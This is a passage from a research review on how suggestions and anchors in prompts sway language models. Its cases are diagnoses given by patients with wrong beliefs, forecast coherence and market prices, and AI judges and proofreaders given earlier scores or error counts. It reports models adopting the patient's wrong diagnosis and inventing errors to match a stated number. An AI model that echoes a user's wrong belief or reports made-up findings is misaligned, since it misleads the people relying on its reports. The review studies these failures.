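The abstract also reports that correct interventions improved accuracy by up to 40%. That figure seems to come from small groups of difficult cases with a baseline of 19%. In those groups, even incorrect suggestions raised accuracy, to between 29% and 44%. The researchers had chosen one of the groups because the doctor's diagnosis was far from correct in the original run, so almost any second attempt would probably have scored higher.

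### Patients with a diagnosis of their own

Real patients who have a theory about their illness usually let it affect how they describe their symptoms, rather than just stating it once. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had GPT-4o-mini play patients in 1,273 cases from the same exam set. For each case, they picked the wrong option that seemed most tempting as a patient's own explanation. In one version of the consultation, the patient described everything neutrally. In the other, the patient believed the wrong explanation throughout, stressed the facts that fitted it and played down the rest, but left nothing out.

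Six models each talked to the patients for three rounds and then chose an answer. The researchers ran the whole set three times.

| Model | Correct, neutral patient | Correct, patient with a wrong belief | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | −8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | −7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | −22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | −19.5 |
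| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | −39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | −25.8 |

All six are old models. The reasoning model o1-mini, which the researchers tested for comparison, fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%.

Across the six models, between 47% and 81% of errors matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one third expected if errors fell evenly on the three wrong options. That comparison overstates the effect of the patient's belief, because they deliberately chose the most tempting wrong option, which would attract more than a third of the errors even if the patient hadn't mentioned it.

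GPT-3.5-Turbo was wrong in 75% of the consultations with biased patients, and 81% of these errors matched the patient's belief, so it gave the patient's wrong answer in about 61% of these consultations. With neutral patients, it was wrong in only 36% of consultations, so it can't have given that answer in more than 36% of them. The patient's behaviour therefore raised the frequency of the answer by at least 25 percentage points. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same calculation gives 16% with biased patients and at most 27% with neutral ones, so we can't tell how much more often it gave the patient's answer.

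Naming the wrong diagnosis probably accounts for only part of these losses. In BiasMedQA, a single sentence about the patient's conviction lowered the score of a slightly earlier version of GPT-3.5 by about 21 points on the same exam set, compared with 39 in the full consultation. The formats differ, but selective emphasis and three rounds of insistence are a likely reason for the larger loss. Zuo and colleagues say their patients are a deliberately strong test and may exaggerate what happens in ordinary consultations.

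A simulated patient's way of speaking can also affect the diagnosis. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retells exam cases in different voices without changing the clinical facts. For one case, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia, when the story used a clinical voice. When it used a voice shaped by the patient's culture, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations, apparently because they mistook a metaphor for a symptom. A biased patient who speaks differently from a neutral one could therefore change a model's answer even without suggesting a disease.

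### Questions that assume a diagnosis

Patients may also ask questions that assume a diagnosis without arguing for it. Someone who has found a small bump under their arm might ask for the best treatments for lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. A doctor would probably explain that lymphoma is rare and ask about the bump, but a model might list treatments such as chemotherapy and radiation.

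Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, collected 1,103 Reddit questions to which verified clinicians had responded by correcting an assumption instead of simply answering. Some of the assumptions were diagnoses, while others concerned matters such as a faulty heart-rate reading or a dangerous diet. The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models and counted how often a reply addressed at least one false assumption, and how often it still provided what the patient had asked for because of a false assumption.

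| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Answered as if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% |

GPT-5 must have done both in at least 61% of its replies, since the two figures add up to 161%. Physicians on the team read ten replies in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption. In three of them, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. The physicians also found that models often responded to the diagnosis a patient had assumed without first asking about the wider symptoms, which they describe as diagnostic anchoring. They don't give a rate for this.

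We can infer little from these replies about how probable the models judged the false assumptions to be. When the researchers listed the assumptions in the prompt, GPT-5 addressed them in every reply but still answered as if they were true in 60% of cases. A model can assign lymphoma a low probability and still explain how doctors treat it. Such an answer can harm a patient, but it doesn't show that the model assigned lymphoma a higher probability because the question mentioned it. To test for that effect, the researchers would have to compare each question with a version that describes the bump without mentioning lymphoma.

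### Influence without a named diagnosis

A prompt can favour one disease over another without suggesting either as the diagnosis. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) created 195 artificial patients, each with two equally severe diseases. A model playing the doctor saw a list of all the possible diseases, with a reminder that the patient might have more than one, and could ask up to 20 questions. Each patient had two consultations, one that opened with three findings pointing to the first disease and one that opened with three pointing to the second.

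GPT-5.6 identified the disease behind the opening findings in 65% of consultations and the other disease in 32%. For Gemma-4, these rates were 58% and 41%. GPT-5.6's final answer included both diseases in 17% of consultations and only the opening disease in 47%. Each patient's two diseases were tested in both roles, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. Naming can't explain it either, because the list named every disease. Nor can a tendency to please the patient, because the patient didn't suggest any disease.

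The early findings seem to work partly by steering the doctor's questions. In 216 other consultations with four open-weight models, Kesmen and colleagues repeatedly gave the transcript so far to a fresh run, which wasn't told what the doctor suspected, and had it list the diagnoses the transcript supported. The lists included the opening disease more often than an equally severe second one, by 8 percentage points at the start and 16 when the doctor stopped. The interval for the 16-point gap runs from 2 to 29 points, so the increase is uncertain. If the increase is real, the doctor's questions had produced more evidence for the opening disease.

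*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes anchoring in human clinicians as an effect on how they first weigh information, not on what evidence they look for. By that definition, a gap that grows as the doctor asks their own questions is closer to confirmation bias.

A further test of GPT-5.6 on 97 patients varied the opening findings. When two of the three findings fitted both diseases instead of only the first, the model identified the second disease in 51% of consultations, up from 37%. It named both diseases in 32%, up from 27%, but this increase could be due to chance.

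Knowing where a case comes from can also change a diagnosis, sometimes for the better. Suppose a finding on a scan is ten times as likely with a certain rare disease as with a common one. In an ordinary clinic, where the common disease might be a hundred times as frequent, it is still ten times as likely to be the cause. In a quiz that features both diseases equally often, the rare disease is ten times as likely to be the cause.

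Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, tested this with 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each patient's history and a written description of the images, and asked for a main diagnosis and two alternatives. In the first prompt, they gave no further context. In the second, they told the model, correctly, that this was a quiz in which rare diseases and unusual presentations were more likely. In the third, they told it, falsely, that the patient had come to a primary care clinic.

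| Context in the prompt | Main diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 64.9% |
| Quiz | 60.2% | 70.2% |
| Primary care | 52.8% | 59.9% |

In one case, the patient had pelvic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection linked to a contraceptive coil. Without context, Claude listed pelvic inflammatory disease, diverticulitis and colorectal cancer. When told that this was a quiz, it put actinomycosis first.

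The changes are modest. The quiz prompt produced 17 more correct lists and the clinic prompt produced 16 fewer. For the main diagnosis alone, the quiz prompt's gain was small enough to be due to chance. Claude ran each prompt only once and may have seen the published cases in training. Still, the results are consistent with Claude adjusting to the stated frequency of diseases, which is a reasonable response to evidence. The third prompt did harm because the information in it was false.

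### How much comes from the mention itself

Most of these studies record which diagnosis a model chose but not the probability it assigned. If a suggestion raises a wrong diagnosis from 5% to 30%, the results don't show it as long as the right one stays ahead, while a tiny shift can produce an error if the two were nearly tied. We therefore can't convert the losses in accuracy into shifts in log-odds, or check whether a suggestion changed a model's probabilities more than the evidence justified.

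*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tracks the probability a model gives to one chosen wrong diagnosis in 318 cases where misleading evidence appears partway through. The probability rose after the misleading evidence, and part of the increase remained after the model had seen all the original evidence. Accuracy fell by up to 26.7 points. But misleading clinical evidence is much more than a mention of a diagnosis, so some rise in probability was justified.

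In the same experiments, the researchers made a more neutral comparison by inserting either a repetition of earlier evidence or clinically irrelevant text. Neither told the model anything new about the disease, yet its next diagnosis differed between the two versions in 5.5 to 34.4% of comparisons. Some changes of diagnosis after a suggestion may therefore have little to do with the disease it names. A control prompt should include an equally long sentence that names no disease, but the standard BiasMedQA comparison has no such sentence.

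Many of the suggestions also combine a mention with social pressure, because the simulated patients insist on their belief and the imaginary colleagues form a majority. *ROUNDS* (2026) is better designed to separate the two. In a conversation, a model first makes its own diagnosis and is then told that others favour a particular wrong one. The wrong disease stays the same for each case, but the prompt attributes it either to several experienced clinicians or to several neighbours with no medical training. Other versions describe a panel of five doctors split three to two or four to one.

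Both prompts name the same disease, so if a model switches more often when the clinicians suggest it than when the neighbours do, the difference measures the effect of expertise. The neighbours' version is closer to a bare mention of the disease, since their opinion is weak evidence. It still puts some pressure on the model, because the neighbours agree with one another and the prompt includes a request to reconsider.

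BiasMedQA's sentence about herbal remedies comes closest to a bare mention, because it offers no opinion about the patient. CLIMB removes both the suggestion and the pressure, so it measures the effect of early evidence without either. Jhang told the model that the labels on everyday decisions were picked at random, but none of these medical studies did so for the named disease. A medical version of Jhang's test could name a randomly chosen disease, state in the prompt that the choice was random, and ask for the probability of every option.

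## Question wording and supplied estimates in forecasting

A forecasting tool built on a language model receives a question, such as whether China will blockade Taiwan before September 2026. It searches the news, perhaps looks up the price on a prediction market, and writes a probability. The question, the news articles and the market price can all mention the possibility of a blockade, and the price also supplies an estimate of its probability. Nobody knows the outcome when the tool runs, so researchers often check first whether its forecasts are consistent with each other.

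### A question and its opposite

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) wrote logically linked versions of questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes/no questions about future events. Ten pairs asked about an event and its opposite, and ten asked about the same event in different words. Ten series each asked the same question at six thresholds, such as whether Russia would control at least 70%, 75% and so on up to 95% of the Donbass region. The researchers put these questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-32B, first in separate chats and then with the linked questions in one chat.

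In separate chats, Gemini gave 35% to a blockade of Taiwan and 88% to no blockade, a total of 123%. Suppose the model has to trade at these prices. A bettor can sell it one contract that pays $1 if there is a blockade and another that pays $1 if there isn't. The model pays $0.35 + $0.88 = $1.23 and gets back exactly $1:

| Outcome | Contract on a blockade | Contract on no blockade | Model's result |
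|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | +$0.65 | −$0.88 | −$0.23 |
| No blockade | −$0.35 | +$0.12 | −$0.23 |

Such a set of bets, which loses money whatever happens, is called a Dutch book. If the total is below 100%, the bettor buys both contracts instead. Gemma's answers to the same two questions were 15% and 80%, so it would lose five cents.

Gemini put the probability of a blockade at 35% when asked about it directly, but its answer to the negated question implied 12%. The direct question gave odds almost four times as high, a difference of 1.37 in log-odds. Both questions name a blockade, so this gap measures the effect of negating the question, not the effect of naming a blockade.

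When linked questions were asked in separate chats, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a chat, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of 30. These rates include every deviation, however small, and a series of six thresholds counts as a violation if any two of its answers are out of order.

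Some of the violations are also debatable. Qwen gave a 70% chance that courts would block new restrictions on postal voting and a 60% chance that courts would strike them down. Filbry and colleagues treat these as the same event, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers are coherent. Gemini's answers of 30% for blocking and 35% for striking down are incoherent, because striking down a rule also blocks it.

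Within a single chat, the model can subtract its earlier answer from 100%, as GPT-5 could in the election experiment. Gemini might then answer 35% and 65% if the blockade question came first, or 88% and 12% if the negated question came first. Both pairs are coherent, but the chance of a blockade is 35% in the first and 12% in the second.

### How far forecasts are from coherent

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of such violations as well as their frequency. They calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar of total stake. This profit also shows how far the probabilities are from coherent. If it is 0.01, changing each probability by at most one percentage point could make the whole set coherent. For the Taiwan pair it is 0.115, because lowering each answer by 11.5 points brings their total to 100%.

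The researchers gave 15 models a stock's daily returns for the past 60 trading days, without naming the company. They then asked 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session, covering four ranges of returns and every combination of them. Across 100 such cases, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even for gpt-oss-120b, the profit was at least 0.001 in 48 cases, though it reached 0.01 in only six.

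Accuracy varied much less. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

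The errors did not always inflate the probability of the specific possibility. In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small loss, 0.3833 to a small gain, and 0.8167 to a small change in either direction. The combined range received 0.033 more than the sum of its two parts. This is the opposite of the subadditivity that support theory predicts, in which the parts add up to more than the whole. When Andrews and Sarkar asked gpt-oss-120b for all 14 probabilities in one request, its incoherence almost disappeared.

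### A lean towards "yes" and other errors

Asking a model for the probability of an event and of its opposite can help identify why its forecasts are incoherent. A model that leans towards "yes" overestimates both, so the two probabilities regularly total more than 100%. If its answers only vary at random, some pairs total more than 100% and others less. A pull towards 50%, like the one in Zhu and Griffiths's account, leaves the total at 100%. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that language models have such a pull and may give 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%.

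Gemini gave a 60% probability to Russia controlling at least 70% of Donbass and an 80% probability to it controlling at least 75%, even though the second outcome implies the first. A uniform lean towards "yes" would raise both answers without reversing their order, so it can't explain this error.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 scenarios, such as someone taking an exam, and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. For 14 models, the two answers added up to more than 100% on average, by 4.2 to 16.6 points. The average total was below 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 (94.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92.3%).

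Cho and Koshiyama call it optimism when a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%, but the total doesn't show which probability is too high. A model that gave 40% to success and 80% to failure would count as optimistic by 20 points. The results are equally consistent with a tendency to give higher probabilities to whichever outcome the question asks about.

Subtracting a fixed amount from every answer would help much more with GPT-5.4 than with Claude Haiku 4.5, because GPT-5.4's average excess is larger and varies less. Its totals exceeded 100% by 10.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.0. Haiku's exceeded 100% by 6.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 11.7. If the totals follow a bell curve, about 8% of GPT-5.4's pairs and 30% of Haiku's total less than 100%.

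Training can change whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no". Cho and Koshiyama found that versions trained to chat had lower totals than their base models in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and higher totals in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". The same model can even lean both ways. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen leaned towards "yes" in its written answers and towards "no" in its first-token probabilities.

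Repeated runs help separate random variation from errors that recur. Gpt-oss-120b gave the same answer in all five runs to 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so most of its incoherence was not random. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 and a news search. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have totaled 100%, but they typically missed by about 22 percentage points (an average squared error of 0.047). Averaging ten runs reduced violations of the rules about totals by 42% and of the rule about thresholds by 53%. Independent random errors should have shrunk by at least two thirds, so some of the inconsistency must have recurred across runs.

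Making forecasts coherent can make one of them less accurate. The smallest correction that makes Gemini's 35% and 88% coherent changes them to 23.5% and 76.5%. If no blockade happens, the squared error on the first question falls from 0.123 to 0.055, but on the second it rises from 0.014 to 0.055. This kind of correction always lowers the combined error, but someone who asked only the second question gets a worse forecast.

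Yuan and colleagues found that such a correction improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%. Asking another language model to reconcile the forecasts removed every inconsistency but made the score 4.0% worse. An earlier repair in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) improved only the kinds of consistency it was optimized for, and didn't improve accuracy. Yuan and colleagues got the best result, a 9.3% improvement, by training a model to read the reasoning behind all the linked forecasts. Without that reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. This makes sense, because the numbers 35% and 88% are enough to detect a problem, but deciding which of them to change requires the evidence.

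### The same probability as a gain or a loss

Wording can also affect the advice a model gives based on a finished forecast. For example, someone may tell a model that a treatment has a 60% chance of working, or a 40% chance of not working, and ask whether to have it. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 such scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal rights, and asked seven models to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

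The models' answers changed with the wording in 32.4% of comparisons. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.63% of comparisons switched between "yes" and "no". In the most common change, a model answered "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in 63% of comparisons and the other models in 22 to 33%.

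Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to different wordings. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the two versions led to different answers in only 6.7% of comparisons.

The loss wording also raised the models' ratings of risk on a five-point scale, by 0.54 points when success had a 20% chance and by 0.11 points when it had an 80% chance. The loss wording contains the number 80 in the first case and 20 in the second, so the size of the number may contribute to the effect. It can't fully explain the effect, though, because the rating rose even when the loss wording had the smaller number.

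These models did not have to estimate a probability, so the study shows an effect on advice rather than on belief. A real user who talks about failure may be worried about failing, and a more cautious answer might suit that person. Stating both probabilities removes the bias, but it also removes this clue that the user may be worried.

### What the news adds

Retrieved news can name a possibility too, but it usually brings evidence as well. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 150 questions from prediction markets. The models answered each question first without news and then with up to ten snippets published before the question was created. Averaging the results over the four models gives these rates of correct answers:

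| Topic | Without news | With news | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 |

The overall rate barely changed, from 64% to 62%. Each topic had only 25 questions, so the differences between topics are uncertain. The study's Brier scores are even less reliable. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, but its Brier score was 0.40. If it had given at least 50% probability to each answer it chose, its score could not have been worse than 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. This could be because the calculation treated some of its confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes".

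Karkar and Chopra conclude that models give too much weight to rumours. Their main example is a question about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. They write that a model correctly answered "no" at first, then switched to "yes" after reading headlines about a likely increase. However, in their transcript, the model answers "no" both times, and its probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 42%.

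Besides rumours, the snippets reported that tariffs had just risen, to as much as 145% by some accounts. The model's first answer had not reflected this increase, which made a further rise to above 150% much more plausible. A higher forecast was therefore reasonable, even though the further rise didn't happen.

Karkar and Chopra attribute another example to too much weight on recent news, but this explanation is also open to doubt. The model's probability that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13 rose from 34% to 54%, and the correct answer was "no". But the model's first answer had given a probability of 50 to 65% if the index had already reached 6,000. The snippets reported that the index had recently returned to that level, so the second forecast roughly followed the model's earlier reasoning.

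A clearer error involved a question about when applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open. The news snippets were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, so the model took the question to be about the show. Its probability fell from 58% to 35%.

News helps forecasts more when the search is better. The AIA Forecaster, built by Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs several agents that choose their own searches and follow up on what they find. On 64 questions from live markets, it had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. In another test, the score was 0.123 without search, 0.122 with a fixed set of queries to a weaker search service, and 0.114 with the best search by agents. Karkar and Chopra used the question itself as the search query, which may explain why their models gained so little from news.

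Searching for the question's own words is also more likely to find articles about a possible blockade than about ordinary shipping, much as a chatbot picks examples to fit a user's hypothesis. None of these experiments measured this effect separately. Andrews and Sarkar did find that adding a company's name and a headline about it made gpt-oss-120b's forecasts less coherent, but they don't report whether its accuracy also changed.

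### Starting from somebody else's number

The person asking for a forecast may add their own estimate. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's tests, the request included a note saying that the writer knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. This note and another expressing optimism about the stock increased gpt-oss-120b's incoherence the most. A remark that the writer's phone battery was at 70% also increased it, but by a smaller amount.

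An anchor can make a model's answers incoherent because an event and its opposite can't both have a 70% chance. If the two answers would otherwise total 100% and the note pulls each a tenth of the way towards 70%, they will total 104%. The study reports only the guaranteed profits, so we can't tell whether the answers moved towards 70%. Its measure can detect shifts of a fraction of a percentage point, which may be why a random number had an effect here but not in earlier tests of the same model.

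A market price deserves much more weight than a gut feeling because it combines the judgments of many people with money at stake. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-5.1 uses market prices from 856 "mention markets", in which people bet on whether a company will say a particular word during its next call with investors. For example, the price might imply a 91% chance that Apple will say "China". The model could also read the transcript of the previous call and recent news.

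| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without transcript, news or price | 0.2635 |
| GPT-5.1 with transcript and news | 0.1991 |
| The same, with the price added as plain text | 0.1674 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price and update it | 0.1470 |
| The price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% price and 30% updated forecast | 0.1392 |

Seeing the market price improved the forecasts, and instructions to update it improved them further. But GPT-5.1 would have done even better by copying the price, so it gave the price too little weight. The instructions also told the model to lean towards the price when uncertain and said that the market is often right, so part of the further improvement may come from giving the price more weight rather than from reasoning better about the evidence.

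The updated forecast and the price fell on opposite sides of 50% in 70 cases, and the price was closer to the outcome in 42 of them. The model did better when the price was between 50% and 70%, where it was closer to the outcome in 22 of 38 cases, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The final mixture's score was only 0.001 better than the price's. At one point Kim and colleagues give the price's score as 0.1441 instead of 0.1402, a discrepancy larger than this gain.

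A pull towards a good estimate can make a forecast more accurate and less useful at the same time. Suppose the price is typically off by 10 percentage points and the model's own forecast by 15, and that their errors are independent. The best combination gives the price a weight of about 69% and the model 31%. Its typical error is

√[1 / (1/10² + 1/15²)] ≈ 8.3 points

If the prompt includes the market price and the model copies it, the model's typical error falls from 15 to 10 points, so it looks like a better forecaster. But combining its forecast with the price no longer reduces the error, because the two numbers are the same. The model's agreement with the market is also no longer evidence that the market is right.

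If a model moves its forecast only part of the way towards the price, the forecast still reflects some of the model's own information. But combining that forecast with the price counts the price twice. If the updated forecasts in Kim and colleagues' mixture were already half price and half the model's own judgment, the mixture as a whole was 85% price. Correcting for the double counting requires knowing how far the model moved.

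The AIA Forecaster shows both sides of this. On ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, Alur and colleagues compared forecasts with and without search and with and without the price:

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model with search by agents | 0.085 | 0.075 |

When given the market price but no search, the model again did worse than the price alone, which scored 0.096. With both the price and search, it did better. Giving the price to the model without search also closed 42% of the gap between it and the model that had search but no price. Alur and colleagues warn that prices can therefore hide differences in forecasting ability, which will reappear on questions that have no market.

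They then looked for the weighted combination of forecast and market price with the lowest Brier score. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the forecaster scored 0.126 and the price 0.111. The best combination gave the forecaster a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and scored 0.106. Adding the forecast helped, even though it was less accurate than the price, because it contained information the price lacked. The questions cover only 322 separate markets, each at five dates, so they provide weaker evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

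On the easier ForecastBench questions, the best combination gave the forecaster a weight of 0.87 and the price only 0.14. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing to their system's forecasts. But the forecaster's score in this comparison, 0.075, is the same as that of the version that had been given the price. If they used that version, the low weight doesn't show that the price was uninformative, because the forecast already included it.

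## Telling AI judges and human overseers what to expect

Companies use language models to grade other models' answers, proofread documents and look for security flaws in code. The reviewing model's prompt may include an earlier grade, the number of errors to look for, or another tool's verdict. Any of these can make the model report more problems. A longer list may mean only that the model is reporting problems on weaker evidence, not that it reviewed the work more carefully.

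### Flagging more and discriminating better

Suppose a model screens 10,000 chatbot answers, 200 of which (2%) contain a serious error. It flags 80% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. Someone then tells the model in the prompt that serious errors are common, and the rates rise to 90% and 15%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers flagged | 160 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Good answers flagged | 490 of 9,800 | 1,470 of 9,800 |
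| All flags | 650 | 1,650 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 11% |

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies Bayes' rule to surveillance alerts, and the rule gives the same result here. The odds before the flag are 2 to 98, and a flag multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. That ratio falls from 16 to 6, so the odds that a flag is right fall from 0.33 to 0.12.

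The model flags more answers after the change, but it is no better at telling bad answers from good ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of models that check whether documents are up to date, measures discrimination as the detection rate minus the false alarm rate on matched clean cases. By that measure, the model scores 75 points both before and after the change. If its internal scores for good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width, the rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.96 before the change and 0.95 after.

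Flagging more answers can still be the right choice. Catching each additional bad answer adds 49 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed error could kill someone but not if it would only annoy a customer. An experiment that contains only bad answers would show the share caught rising from 80% to 90%, but it couldn't measure the increase in false alarms.

### A judge that sees an earlier score

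In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models graded 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2 had written the texts to be competent but unexceptional. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another, the researchers added a statement that the text was a revision, the attempt number, and an earlier score, which they had drawn at random from below the pass mark. Each model graded each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperature settings, which control how random the output is.

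| Model | Change in score | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The size of the earlier score sometimes made no difference. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average grade of 5.0 when it saw no earlier score and about 4.4 when it saw one. The probability that the grade would begin with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 0.07 to almost 1, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model seems to have reacted to being told that the text had failed before. On a summary, however, its grade rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, which looks like ordinary anchoring. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the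 experiment didn't test whether a high score would raise the grades.

It also can't show that the lower grades were less accurate, because the texts had no correct grade. A judge that doesn't know the score is random might reasonably treat an earlier failure as evidence that a text is weak. The same researchers also ran a test with known answers, using 441 cases that people had sorted into three classes. The cases came from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited or off-topic content.

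An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of these cases. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of them correctly when the prompt included no label, and 11.3% when it included the classifier's wrong label. The classifier had labelled the other 219 cases correctly, so the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It had labelled 167 of them correctly without a label in the prompt, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those.

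These losses show the harm of trusting a wrong label. The older classifier was right in about half of all cases, well above the one third expected from guessing among three classes, so it was reasonable to give its labels some weight. Every label shown to GPT-4.1 in this test was wrong, so we can't tell whether the old labels would have done more harm than good across all 441 cases.

### A proofreader that knows how many errors to find

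Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to list the grammatical errors in 123 passages from essays by learners of English. Each passage had four sentences and three to seven errors. Some prompts gave no number, while others said the passage contained exactly the true number of errors, two more, or two fewer. The table shows how far the average number of reported errors was from the true number.

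| Model | No number given | True number | Two too many | Two too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +0.1 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | 0.0 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The high and low numbers in the prompts differed by four. Switching between them changed the error counts reported by the GPT and Claude models by 3.3 to 3.7, an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94, and those reported by the Gemini models by 0.2 or less. Yang warns against concluding that the Gemini models resist anchoring, because both reported too few errors regardless of the prompt.

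In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six errors, it listed six. The five new ones were four complaints about spaces before punctuation marks and one about an article, and none matched the three real errors it had missed. On another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 when the prompt gave no number and two when the prompt said there were two.

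Some evaluations score a proofreader only on whether it reports the right number of errors. Under the count score that Yang examined, a model that reports 12 errors in a text with five gets 0.59, and one that reports five gets a perfect 1, even if all five are imaginary. Stating the true number in the prompt raised GPT-5.4's count score from 0.58 to 0.99, but its separate score for finding the right errors stayed at 0.20. Even a wrong number improved GPT-5.4's count score, because the model reported too many errors when the prompt gave no number.

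In a second experiment, the models also wrote out the corrected text for 83 passages, which allowed a stricter check of their edits. Stating the true number raised the count score by 0.22 on average and the edit score by 0.04.

Stating a number could still help, though. All six models scored best at finding the right errors when the stated number was two too low. The score gives more weight to avoiding false errors than to finding every real one, so a model does well by listing only the errors it is surest of. We would expect this if the number changes how many errors a model lists but not how it ranks them. The true number helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 much more than the others, raising its score from 0.28 to 0.51.

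Going along with the stated number isn't clearly irrational. A teacher who says that a passage contains exactly six errors has presumably counted them, and Yang notes that the study's design can't separate anchoring from following instructions. But a sensible proofreader who could find only one error would say so, whereas GPT-4o listed as many as it was told to expect.

### A code auditor that sees a tool's verdict

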